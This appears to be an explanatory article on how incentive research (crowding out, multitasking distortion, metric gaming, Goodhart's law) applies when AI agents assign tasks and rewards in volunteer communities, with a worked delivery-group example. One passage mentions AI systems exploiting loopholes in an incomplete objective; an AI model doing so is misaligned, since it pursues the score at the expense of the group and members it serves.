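# What incentive research predicts when AI agents assign work and rewards in communities

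## How an AI agent comes to assign work and share out rewards

An AI agent is a program that acts by itself, such as by sending messages or making payments, to pursue a goal someone has given it. An AI allocator is an AI agent that offers or assigns tasks to people, scores their work, or distributes rewards. Some volunteer groups, open-source software projects and online communities have begun to hand this kind of management to software. Their members, the people who do the work, may or may not be paid.

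Companies began using software to assign work before communities did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that software in ride-hailing and logistics already allocates and sequences tasks, sets performance measures and enforces norms of conduct, and that a growing literature links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Older research on the economics of incentives predicts that such schemes can weaken people's wish to help, draw effort away from whatever is not measured, and teach people to raise their measured performance without doing the good it is meant to reflect. Economists developed most of this research with human managers and paid employees in mind, so how far it applies to a community where an AI assigns work and rewards is an open question.

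### One cycle of an allocator

In an example with invented figures, a food-delivery group has 100 volunteers. Each gives 10 unpaid hours a month, 7 on logged one-hour trips and 3 on unlogged care, such as sitting with a lonely recipient or showing a newcomer the route. An AI allocator offers and scores the trips, and it can share out up to $2,500 a month. Someone proposes a reward of $2 per logged trip. At the current 700 trips a month, that would total $1,400, or $14 per volunteer.

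The allocator starts with the log, the households' requests, and the hours when members are free. It uses these records to pick a member for each trip and sends an offer, which the member can refuse. An allocator that assigns work gives the member the trip without asking. After the delivery, the member marks the trip as done, perhaps with a photo, and the allocator gives the contribution a number, called the score. In the simplest version, a logged trip scores one and everything else scores zero. Rewards depend on the score and may include performance pay (money that rises with the score or with measured output), a place in a ranking, or first pick of next week's trips. A careful group adds an audit, which is an independent check of a sample of contributions after the allocator has scored them.

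Then the allocator, or whoever runs it, changes the rules based on the new records. If members near the depot accept offers fastest and the allocator therefore sends them more, next month's log will contain more of their trips, and their lead will look better founded than it is. Because each round's output is the next round's input, a gap in the records persists and may well widen.

### Agents that already hire people

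The best-known case of AI agents acting as employers is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that agents could hire people for jobs in the physical world. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes the process. A developer connects an agent to the site. The agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, then messages one person or posts an open listing, which the site calls a bounty. The site holds the payment in escrow during the job, and the agent releases it after checking the proof, typically a photo with a time or location stamp. The agent therefore does most of what an allocator in a community does, but the workers are strangers rather than members.

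How much work gets done this way is much less certain than the publicity suggests. In March 2026, Becher reported more than 590,000 registered workers and, according to a co-founder, about 5,500 finished jobs, or less than one job per hundred workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gave the platform's own figure of 776,000 sign-ups. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises over 787,000 profiles but gives no total for completed jobs. A WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

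Counts of listings need the same caution. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. Thirty-seven were marked "completed", but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The home page gave the number of bounties as 12,049. That figure probably counted places for workers, since the 303 listings offered exactly that many in total, and a single request for social-media followers can have room for 500 people.

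It is also hard to tell how many of the clients are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, and the site labelled all 99 "human". *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot, from May 31, and found 779 listings that advertised a real task. Of these, 72 had an agent or bot label and 676 had a human label, but the labels come from users or the platform and do not establish who controlled the task. According to JURIST, the hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replicating these early measurements across platforms and over time before generalising from them. RentAHuman shows that an agent can run the steps from offer to payment, but it is weak evidence of how people behave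 when an agent does so, and even weaker evidence of how volunteers would behave.

### Formulas, trained rankings and language models

An AI allocator can decide in different ways. The simplest is a fixed formula written by a person, such as $2 per logged trip, which lets members work out the result themselves. Matching algorithms are similar but more elaborate. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes one that takes in the tasks, the workers, their skills and any constraints, and computes the assignment with the highest total value. One strength of such algorithms, according to the paper, is that people can often prove them correct and inspect every step.

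A trained ranking system learns from past records. It might predict which members will accept and complete a trip, and list them first. Nobody sets its weights by hand, and they change when it is retrained on new data. A language-model agent reads instructions and records in ordinary prose and produces a decision, often with reasons. It can take account of a note that the lift was broken, which a formula would ignore. It may also score the same trip differently when a member describes it in different words.

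Many real allocators will combine methods, and which method does which part of the work can matter. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment on splitting a budget among AI workers on a shared project. In one version, a language model divided the money directly. In the other, it only estimated how much quality each task would yield at each level of spending, and a conventional optimisation algorithm divided the money. The version with the algorithm preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have bought, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank and the projects got harder. Since all the workers were AI agents, the experiment measured only how well the allocator calculated the split. It did not test what happens when people resent their share or find a way to inflate it.

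For the same reason, one cannot get an answer by pooling the evidence on "algorithms". A study of drivers under a company's secret ranking does not establish how volunteers would respond to a formula they had voted for. Neither case is much help in predicting how people would respond to a language model that a member can try to persuade.

### The principal-agent problem, in a firm and in a community

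However the allocator is built, it has to get people to do work that it cannot fully observe. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The terms are confusing here because the "agent" in this theory is the person doing the work, such as a member of the delivery group, while the AI agent is on the principal's side.

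The economist Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on such problems. His prize lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), names two difficulties: the parties' preferences do not align, and the principal measures performance imperfectly. An incentive problem arises only when both are present. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) illustrates this with car insurance. If all drivers took the same care however well insured they were, full cover would do no harm. If insurers could see every careless act, they could refuse to pay for those and cover everything else. Similarly, a fixed salary is enough for an employee who always acts in both parties' interest.

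Where both difficulties are present, the textbook remedy is to tie pay to results. But according to the theory, the harder it is to infer effort from results, the less pay should depend on them, because otherwise people lose pay through bad luck. When members share a common pot, they may free-ride on one another. Suppose the invented delivery group put $2 into a pot for every trip and divided the pot equally. A member who made one more trip would receive two cents for it.

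An AI allocator also adds a principal-agent relationship, in which the group is the principal and relies on the allocator to pursue the group's aims. This relationship can fail too. Tomašev and colleagues point to designers who give an AI system an incomplete objective, and to systems that exploit loopholes in the objective they have. If the group tells its allocator to maximise logged trips, for example, the objective is already flawed before any member responds to the allocator's decisions.

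Firms have ways of coping that do not involve performance pay. Holmström's list includes supervision, career paths, recruitment, job design, and rules such as a ban on working for other companies. A community has few of these. Members can leave freely or just stop answering offers. Often nobody is an employer, and it may be unclear who the principal is, because the households want food and perhaps company, while a donor may want a number of meals to put in an annual report. Volunteers also have different motives. One comes out of duty, another likes the cycling, and a third needs the $14. In his lecture, Holmström calls employees' wish for appreciation the key driver even in firms, and that wish presumably matters more where there is no wage.

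The records are also poorer. Much of the work that keeps a community going is never logged, like the 3 hours of care in the invented group. Members also hold soft information, which is knowledge about each other and the tasks that is missing from the allocator's data. For example, they may know that one recipient is deaf and needs a text before the doorbell, or that two volunteers should not share a shift. An online group may not know who its members are. Throwaway accounts are easy to create, losing one hardly matters to its owner, and one person may hold many. Expulsion, often the heaviest penalty a community has, therefore does little to punish a cheat. Some open reward schemes have been overwhelmed by fakes for this reason.

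So communities are short of both the alternatives that make pay less necessary in a firm and the measurements that make it safe. They are therefore more tempted than firms to use a score, even though they have weaker grounds for trusting it.

### Three ways for a reward to fail

Crowding out happens when a reward, a fine or monitoring reduces intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake or for the cause it serves. A volunteer who drove because neighbours needed food may, once paid, come to see the trip as an hour's work for $2 and decide that it is not worth it.

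Multitasking distortion is the shift of effort from unscored to scored work when only some work earns a reward. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers who spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking because their pay depends on test scores. This can happen even when workers are neither lazy nor dishonest. Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the distortion formally in 1991.

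Metric gaming means raising a score without producing the value it is meant to track. Holmström's lecture cites the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of fake performance. A delivery volunteer could do the same on a small scale by carrying two bags to one address in one trip and logging two.

People often sum up the last two failures as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This popular wording dates from 1997, but *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had broken down. The same paper notes that machine learning makes a measure the target by definition, since training consists of improving a number. A trained allocator is therefore exposed to this problem both through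 its own training and through the members who learn what it rewards.

Goodhart's law is too strong when stated without conditions, and researchers have recently studied mathematically when it holds. The score can be treated as the true value of the work plus a discrepancy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score ever higher is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A few forgotten log entries cause only small errors, so the members with the highest scores will still mostly be those who drove the most. But if members can invent 200 trips, those who do will top the ranking. This analysis assumes that the discrepancy is independent of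 the goal, which is doubtful for people, since the member who fakes trips may also be the one who has stopped driving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation does occur.

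The failures would be hard to see from the delivery group's log. The table applies each failure separately, in an extreme form, to the $2 reward. All the figures are invented.

| What members do (invented) | Real trips a month | Hours of care | Logged trips | Reward bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 700 | 300 | 700 | $1,400 |
| Crowding out: each gives up 2 hours of care | 700 | 100 | 700 | $1,400 |
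| Multitasking distortion: all care hours go to trips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Metric gaming: each trip goes into the log twice | 700 | 300 | 1,400 | $2,800, above the $2,500 limit |

Crowding out could also reduce the number of trips, in which case fewer would be logged and someone might notice. But if it reduces only the care, as in the table, the number of logged trips stays the same. In the other two cases that number rises, by 43% when members abandon the care and by 100% when they log every trip twice. An allocator that updates its rules from logged trips alone would count both increases as success and direct more offers and money to the members responsible.

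## Deciding whether to reward the work at all

People setting up an AI allocator have to decide whether to reward the work before they decide how to score it. The delivery group's members already give 1,000 hours a month without a reward. Adding one makes sense only if it attracts more or better work than it drives away, and economists and psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how often that happens.

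### How a reward can reduce effort

Much of the dispute goes back to a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, described in *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). College students played with a puzzle in three sessions. Deci paid some of them for solving it in the second session and paid nobody in the third. In that last session, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others. A common explanation is that people work out their own motives much as an onlooker would. On this account, a student who was paid to solve puzzles concludes that the money was the reason, and loses interest when it stops.

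Offering money can also change how people understand a request. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that once someone mentions payment, people start weighing the sum against the trouble. On this view, even a payment that isn't tiny can do harm if it looks small beside what else is at stake, such as a sick neighbour's dinner. Penalties can work the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini later found that parents collected their children late more often once day-care centres fined them for it.

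A reward may also signal bad news. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, model a manager who knows something that the worker does not, such as how dull a job is or how likely the worker is to succeed at it. The manager chooses a reward, and the worker considers why the manager thought it necessary before deciding how hard to try. A bonus still gives the worker a reason to try, but it may also suggest that the job is unpleasant or that the manager doubts the worker's commitment. It backfires in this way only if the manager knows more than the worker about something relevant and is more inclined to offer rewards when the news is bad. If managers mostly attached bonuses to promising work, a bonus would encourage people.

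An AI allocator could easily meet both conditions. It sees every refusal, so it knows better than any one member which trips people avoid. If it raises the reward on those trips, members will learn to take a high reward as a warning that the trip is unpopular. A flat $2 that the group set in advance reveals much less about any particular trip, though members may still take it as a sign that the organisers no longer trust them to turn up.

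The same two economists later considered what helping reveals about the helper. In the model that Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, published in 2006, a person chooses the amount of help, *a*, that makes this sum as large as possible:

(*v*ₐ + *v*ᵧ*y*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + *μ*ₐE[*v*ₐ | *a*, *y*] − *μ*ᵧE[*v*ᵧ | *a*, *y*]

Here *y* is the reward per unit of help and *C*(*a*) is the time and trouble the help takes. The person's concern for the cause is *v*ₐ, and their concern for money is *v*ᵧ. The last two terms represent reputation. Each E is what observers believe about the person after seeing the help and the reward on offer. People want to look caring and not greedy, and the weights *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵧ grow as more people see what they do.

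Raising *y* increases the first term but damages the reputation terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 100 drivers in the delivery group drive because they care, and the $2 reward attracts 25 newcomers who want only the money. An onlooker who sees one of the 125 carrying a bag can now be only 80% sure that the driver cares, so the original members lose some of their reputation without doing anything differently. Since even a small reward creates this doubt, the supply of help may drop sharply once any reward is offered. Volunteers can also come to doubt their own motives, so the drop could happen even when nobody is watching.

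Visibility should therefore matter, and Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*. They found that money crowded out people's wish to be well regarded, so payment is more likely to backfire for good deeds that others can see, such as a delivery to a neighbour's door.

### Small payments to charity collectors

The best-known evidence of crowding out among volunteers comes from Israel's donation days, when high-school pupils go door to door in pairs to collect for causes such as cancer research. Gneezy and Rustichini divided 90 pairs, aged about 16, into three equal groups. Every pair heard a talk about the importance of the cause and learned that the results would be public. The experimenters then promised one group 1% of what it collected, promised another 10%, and offered the third no payment. Most people already knew the charities, so how much a pair collected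 depended mainly on how many houses it visited.

| Commission | Average collected per pair (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing | Average of the ten best pairs (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 238.67 | 3 of 30 | 439 |
| 1% | 153.67 | 9 of 30 | 316 |
| 10% | 219.33 | 2 of 30 | 408 |

Pairs offered a 1% commission collected 36% less than unpaid pairs. Pairs offered 10% made up most of that difference but did no better than unpaid pairs. The evidence for the drop is not strong, because with only 30 pairs in each group, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten if the commission had no effect. Much of the drop came from pairs who hardly tried. Among pairs that collected at least 100 shekels, the averages were 282 with no commission, 247 with 1% and 269 with 10%, and these differences were not statistically significant. However, the ten best pairs also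 did clearly worse with the 1% commission, so the drop was not limited to pairs who made little effort.

Gneezy and Rustichini also gave 160 university students a 50-question test. Students averaged 28.4 correct answers with no payment per answer, 23.1 with a tenth of a shekel per answer, and 34.7 with one shekel. A large enough payment therefore improved results on the test, whereas for the charity even 10% only matched the result without payment. The charity result is the closer match for a volunteer group, and it suggests that a group may have to pay a good deal just to get back the effort it had for free.

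People who set incentives do not seem to expect this. The experimenters offered 25 other students 5% of one pair's takings. Each student could choose an unpaid pair or a pair paid 1%, with the 1% coming out of the student's own share. Nineteen chose the paid pair. An organiser's hunch that a small reward can't hurt is therefore poor evidence.

Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, repeated the experiment with 245 pairs. They told the pupils that the researchers were funding the commissions, so that nobody would worry about taking money from the charity. In 1998 even the unpaid pairs had heard the talk and expected the results to be made public. The new study gave one unpaid group similar encouragement and another no incentive at all. The 1% commission again did worse than offering nothing. Stressing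 the importance of the task and promising public recognition did better than offering nothing or either commission. Given the larger sample, the harm from a token payment seems less likely to have been an accident of the original experiment, at least for pupils collecting for charity.

### Evidence against a general crowding-out effect

Across many kinds of task, money seems to have much less effect in either direction. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and converted each into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when pay and performance are unrelated after allowing for other factors. The average was 0.046. But journals tend to publish clear positive results, and a small, noisy study needs a large estimate to get one, so the published average is probably too high. Most corrections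 for this bias lowered it to about 0.02. In field experiments, the corrected effect was zero or tiny, whatever the task, the reward or the people involved. In laboratory experiments, a weak positive effect of 0.07 remained after correction.

These results fit equally poorly with some economists' expectation that pay raises performance and with the view that it generally does harm. The sample's 444 estimates for charitable behaviour, such as giving blood, had a slightly positive uncorrected average of 0.035.

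*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) combined 183 studies covering 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when there were incentives, but less strongly when the reward depended directly on performance. These are correlations, so they do not establish what would happen if a particular group introduced pay. They do suggest that in a delivery group, paying per trip would affect the number of trips, while members' patience at the door would depend more on their intrinsic motivation.

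*Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review by the economist Nicola Lacetera for IZA World of Labor, gives the most favourable reading of incentives for volunteers. In field studies from several countries, T-shirts, gift cards and time off work all increased blood donations without attracting more unsuitable donors. People did not give less after an incentive ended than they had before it began. In informal education centres in rural India, monitoring combined with incentives for attendance reduced teachers' absences both during the scheme and after it. Lacetera notes that many of the negative findings came from surveys or laboratories, where people knew that researchers were watching and may have given the answer that made them look unselfish. This is a good reason to discount surveys, but it is a weaker objection to the findings on charity collectors, which measured the money they collected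 door to door.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, suggest that payment should not crowd out motivation when people already act partly for their own benefit. They start from the idea that people like to signal that they are unselfish. Giving to charity sends that signal clearly, and payment makes it less clear. Getting vaccinated doesn't send a clear signal even without payment, because people also do it to protect themselves. In their experiments, they found no crowding out for behaviour with mixed motives of this kind.

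Other vaccination research is divided. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that a guaranteed $20 raised the vaccination rate by 13 percentage points at first and by 9 over a longer period, with no harm to later vaccination. But Serra Garcia and Szech (2021) found that offering $20 reduced demand for COVID-19 vaccines, and only $100 or more increased it significantly. In *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), one in seven of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults would accept the vaccine unpaid but declined when the question mentioned a payment. The favourable result is based on actual vaccinations, while the unfavourable ones rest largely on what people said they would do. That difference fits Lacetera's explanation, although hesitant people may also be the most likely to find a payment suspicious.

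### Why these results can all hold

Incentives can crowd out goodwill even when their overall effect is near zero. If a payment of $2 a trip adds two hours of driving a month but reduced goodwill takes away two, the group pays for no extra driving. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes displaced people's social motives and sometimes strengthened them. The average effect across such cases could easily be close to zero.

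Averages also hide opposite responses, because the same reward can motivate people who have little wish to help and discourage people who already give generously. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, had 2,058 people in rural Senegal play two donation games with real money. One game rewarded donations, but only up to a fixed threshold. People already giving more than the threshold had nothing to gain by changing their donation, so any change would have to come from how giving felt. These people gave 13% less when there was a reward. The drop was larger among the most generous and when the rewarded game came second. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments and a campaign among 22,468 university alumni in which drawing attention to an incentive worked better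 on people with little wish to help than on people with a strong wish to help.

Part of the gap between Lacetera's successes and the tiny effects in the meta-analysis may come from different measures of success. In an invented example, half of a large population is offered a gift card, and 1.5% of them give blood, compared with 1.0% of the others. The offer raises the donation rate by half, which a blood bank would consider a great success. Yet the correlation between the offer and donating is only about 0.02, because almost no one in either group gives blood.

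The form of the reward matters too. Blood donors mostly received gifts, often just for coming, and people may take a gift as thanks. The pupils earned a commission, which is hard to see as anything but payment.

Gneezy and Rustichini's advice to pay enough or not at all implies that large rewards should work better than small ones, but Cala and colleagues found no such pattern across their studies. The advice may hold for a particular task but not in general. The safest conclusion seems to be that pay has no dependable effect on volunteers' output. It also seems safest to say that the risk of harm is highest when the help is plainly unselfish, other people can see it, the sum is small, and the helpers have been giving freely for some time, which describes the delivery group fairly well.

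### Thanks and badges instead of money

Recognition has the better record with committed volunteers. Wikipedia is a convenient place to test it because its editors are unpaid and the site records every edit. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", the badges that editors award one another, to a random selection of the most productive 1% of contributors. Over the next 90 days, the recipients edited about 60% more than similar editors who had received nothing.

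In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Jana Gallus (2017) studied a symbolic award for newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia, with recipients chosen at random from eligible editors. The award carried no money and could do little for anyone's career, since most editors use pseudonyms. Recipients were about 20% more likely to stay active in the following month, and some effect persisted for a year.

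Badges do not always work, however. In a 2014 follow-up, *No Praise without Effort*, Restivo and van de Rijt gave awards to editors at different levels of activity, and only the most active did more work afterwards. The Wikipedia experiments also didn't compare badges with cash. The 2024 study of charity collectors did, and recognition worked better.

How a group gives recognition probably matters as much as whether it gives thanks or cash. In the psychological experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini review, rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when people expected them and had to perform to earn them. Surprise rewards did not reduce it, and praise increased it. A badge that the allocator promises for every tenth trip is closer to a wage than to thanks. In the 2006 model, public praise also loses some of its effect once observers suspect people of helping in order to get it.

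None of these experiments tested thanks from an AI agent, and members may care little about a message that no person took the time to write. An allocator could instead find members the organisers have overlooked, such as someone who has taken the late shift for six weeks, and ask a coordinator or someone they helped to thank them.

A group with some money might also let members send their reward to a good cause. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) cites an experiment by Alex Imas in which people worked harder for a small charitable reward than for the same amount in cash, but this advantage disappeared as the rewards grew. Other studies comparing the two have found no difference, so the idea is worth trying, but without much confidence that it will work better than cash.

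### A break-even payment for the delivery group

The delivery group can put its own guesses into a simple calculation. All the figures here are invented. To leave aside the question of which work to score, suppose that the group pays for every hour, care included, at the rate for a one-hour trip. Any payment at all removes 3 hours of goodwill per member, and each dollar of the rate adds 1 hour. A member who gives 10 hours unpaid will then give

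hours = 10 − 3 + rate = 7 + rate

for any rate above zero. At $2 the member gives 9 hours and receives $18, so the group spends $1,800 a month and loses 100 hours. At $3 the member is back to 10 hours and the group pays $30 for the same 10 hours it used to get for nothing. That is the break-even rate, and for 100 members it would cost $3,000, more than the $2,500 available. The highest rate the group can afford is about $2.60, which yields 9.6 hours. On these assumptions there is no affordable rate that beats paying nothing.

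The scheme would still be expensive with a larger budget. At $4 an hour, each member gives 11 hours and costs the group $44. Members already gave 10 of those hours for free, so the group pays $44 for one extra hour from each member.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 3 hours of lost goodwill, as the next table shows for a rate of $2.

| Assumption (all invented) | Hours per member | Monthly bill for 100 members |
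|---|---|---|
| No payment | 10 | $0 |
| Payment removes 3 hours; each dollar adds 1 | 9 | $1,800 |
| Payment removes 1 hour; each dollar adds 1 | 11 | $2,200 |
| Payment removes nothing; each dollar adds 1 | 12 | $2,400 |
| Payment has no effect at all | 10 | $2,000 |

The last row, in which the group spends $2,000 and gets nothing for it, best matches the corrected averages for field experiments. The second row is closer to what happened with the charity collectors who were paid 1%. The group can find out which row describes it only by running a small trial, which would have to count hours of care as well as logged trips.

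### Choosing no reward, recognition or pay

A group should start with no reward and continue that way as long as enough of the work gets done and members keep coming back. If good people are drifting away or feel unnoticed, the group should try recognition next. The recognition should be for something the member actually did, should not be promised beforehand, and should come from someone whose opinion the member values.

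Pay is worth trying when recognition has not filled the gap and the group can afford a rate above its break-even point for all the hours it will have to reward, including those it now gets free. The case is stronger where members already have mixed motives or few want to do the task for its own sake. It is also stronger where everybody knows a job is unpleasant, such as a 5 a.m. run to the wholesaler, because members then learn nothing new about it from the offer of pay. The group should still check whether volunteers are just moving from other work. IZA World of Labor cites studies of blood drives in northern Ohio in which part of the increase at drives with rewards came from neighbouring drives without them.

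If the group can afford only a token rate, it should not offer one. It would do better to spend the money on something members will take as thanks, such as a shared meal open to everyone who helped, whatever their score.

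## Choosing what the score counts

The break-even calculation assumed that the delivery group could pay for every hour, including hours spent on care, but the log contains only trips. If the group decides to pay, it also has to choose which work the score will count, and it should expect the work left out to change as well.

### How paying for trips can reduce care

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well. Their argument carries over easily to the delivery group. A member spends *t*₁ hours on trips and *t*₂ hours on care. The effort this costs the member, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. People enjoy some work, so the member gives a certain number of hours unpaid, here 10, and each hour after that is harder than the last. If the group pays *α* for each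 one-hour trip, the member chooses the hours that make this as large as possible:

*αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

With no reward, the member stops at 10 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the group can ask for 7 trips and 3 hours of care and get them. If each trip earns even a small reward *α*, the member replaces all the care with trips, because an hour of care is just as tiring but earns nothing. The member then adds trips until the effort of another would outweigh *α*.

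Holmström and Milgrom then suppose that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work. Any reward for measured work then ruins the outcome, a penalty only discourages that work, and the best contract pays a flat amount. A more accurate log would not help, because it would still omit the essential work. The result also holds for workers who don't mind risk, so it is a separate objection from the worry that people will lose pay through bad luck. Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Homeowners have no good way to measure a builder's attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often do reward punctuality.

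In the delivery group, care is valuable but not essential, so the outcome depends on how much each kind of work is worth and how members respond to rewards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delivery hour is worth $20 to the neighbourhood and each of a member's first 3 care hours is worth $40. Suppose also that there is no crowding out and that, as guessed earlier, each dollar of reward adds one hour of work.

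| Reward per trip (invented) | Trips per member | Care hours per member | Value per member | Monthly bill for 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | $260 | $0 |
| $0.10 | 10.1 | 0 | $202 | $101 |
| $1 | 11 | 0 | $220 | $1,100 |
| $2 | 12 | 0 | $240 | $2,400 |
| $3 | 13 | 0 | $260 | $3,900 |

At $2 a trip, logged trips rise by 71% while the value of the work falls from $260 to $240 per member. The smallest reward does the most damage because it redirects the hours members already give but adds hardly any new ones. A reward of $3 would bring the value back to $260 but would cost well over the $2,500 limit.

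Real volunteers probably wouldn't abandon a lonely neighbour for ten cents. Holmström and Milgrom also give a more general version, in which the two kinds of work compete only partly. Let *B*₁ be the value of one more trip, *B*₂ the value of one more hour of care, and *k* the hours of care that a member drops for each extra trip. If the log is accurate, or members don't mind risk, the best reward is

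*α* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

Members add trips until the effort of one more would outweigh the reward *α*, so the group should set *α* equal to the value of that last trip minus the value of the care it displaces. If trips are worth $20 each and care is worth $40 an hour, the best reward is $10 when each extra trip displaces a quarter of an hour of care, and zero when it displaces half an hour. If it displaces more, the group would do better to discourage trips. But *k* can also be negative, for example if driving to a house makes it easier to stay for a chat. Trips and care then support each other, and the best reward is more than the trip's own value.

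The formula leaves out the budget. It treats the reward as money passing between two parties, because a firm that pays a bonus can offer a lower salary. A volunteer group has no salary to lower, so it can usually afford much less than the formula suggests. The formula still shows which quantity to look for. Before arguing about the rate, a group should try to find out how much less care people take when they make more trips.

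### How closely a score matches value

A simpler model, which Feltham and Xie studied in 1994 and Baker developed later, gives a way to compare scores. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out for two tasks. Let *e* = (*e*₁, *e*₂) be the effort a member puts into each. The true value of the work is *f*·*e* = *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂, and the score is *g*·*e*. Here *f* is the value of a unit of effort on each task, and *g* is how much that unit changes the score. The effort costs the member ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²).

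If the group pays *b* per point, the member chooses *e* = *bg*, putting effort into each task in proportion to its effect on the score. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the member's cost, is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g*). It is largest when

*b* = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g*)

At that rate the surplus is (*f*·*g*)² / 2(*g*·*g*). A score that matched value perfectly would have given ½(*f*·*f*). Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the score can deliver:

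(*f*·*g*)² / ((*f*·*f*)(*g*·*g*)) = cos²*θ*

where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g* when both are drawn as arrows.

Suppose trips and care are equally valuable, *f* = (1, 1), but the score counts only trips, *g* = (1, 0). The best rate is then 1. The member puts one unit of effort into trips and none into care, for a surplus of 1 − ½ = ½. With a perfect score, the member would put one unit into each, for a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1. The angle between *f* and *g* is 45 degrees, and the trips-only score delivers at most half of the attainable surplus, whatever rate the group sets.

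The units of the score don't matter here, because if the allocator gives ten points for a trip instead of one, the group can pay a tenth as much per point. A score also isn't good just because it rises and falls with value. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, points out that a division's earnings and its firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, even though a bonus based on earnings leads managers to neglect the long term. The delivery log could mislead in the same way if cold weather increases both trips and visits. It would seem an excellent guide to all the group's work, but paying for trips would not produce more visits.

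The two models differ in what happens to unscored work. Under the alignment formula, tasks don't compete, and nobody works without a reward. A trips-only score therefore misses an opportunity but doesn't reduce any unscored work. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, members already do some care unpaid, and the reward draws them away from it. A start-up hiring strangers may be closer to the alignment model. A group of committed volunteers has more unpaid work to lose, so competition between tasks should be its first concern.

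*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) combines the two ideas by allowing effort on one task to make the other harder or easier. In one of Budde's examples, the tasks help each other, and a score that would deliver half of the attainable surplus by the simple formula delivers three quarters. The share falls when tasks compete. Suppose that in the trips-and-care case each unit of effort on one task adds half a unit to the marginal cost of the other, with effort measured as a change from what members do unpaid. By Budde's formula, the share of attainable surplus that the score delivers then falls from a half to a quarter. The best reward also falls by half, which matches *α* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂. Judging a score therefore requires considering how members will rearrange their time as well as comparing what the score counts with what the group values.

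### Tests in factories and a bank

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of products for defects and did not record who had made each one. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and traced it to its maker. After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only a letter of encouragement. The order varied between workers. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

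Workers produced 16.2% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their estimated defect rate was 72.4% higher. Defects were rare, so that increase was small in absolute terms. The simple averages were 1.2% of possible defects with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Output still rose after subtracting defects. Whether the bonus was worthwhile therefore depends on how much a faulty alarm harms the person relying on it.

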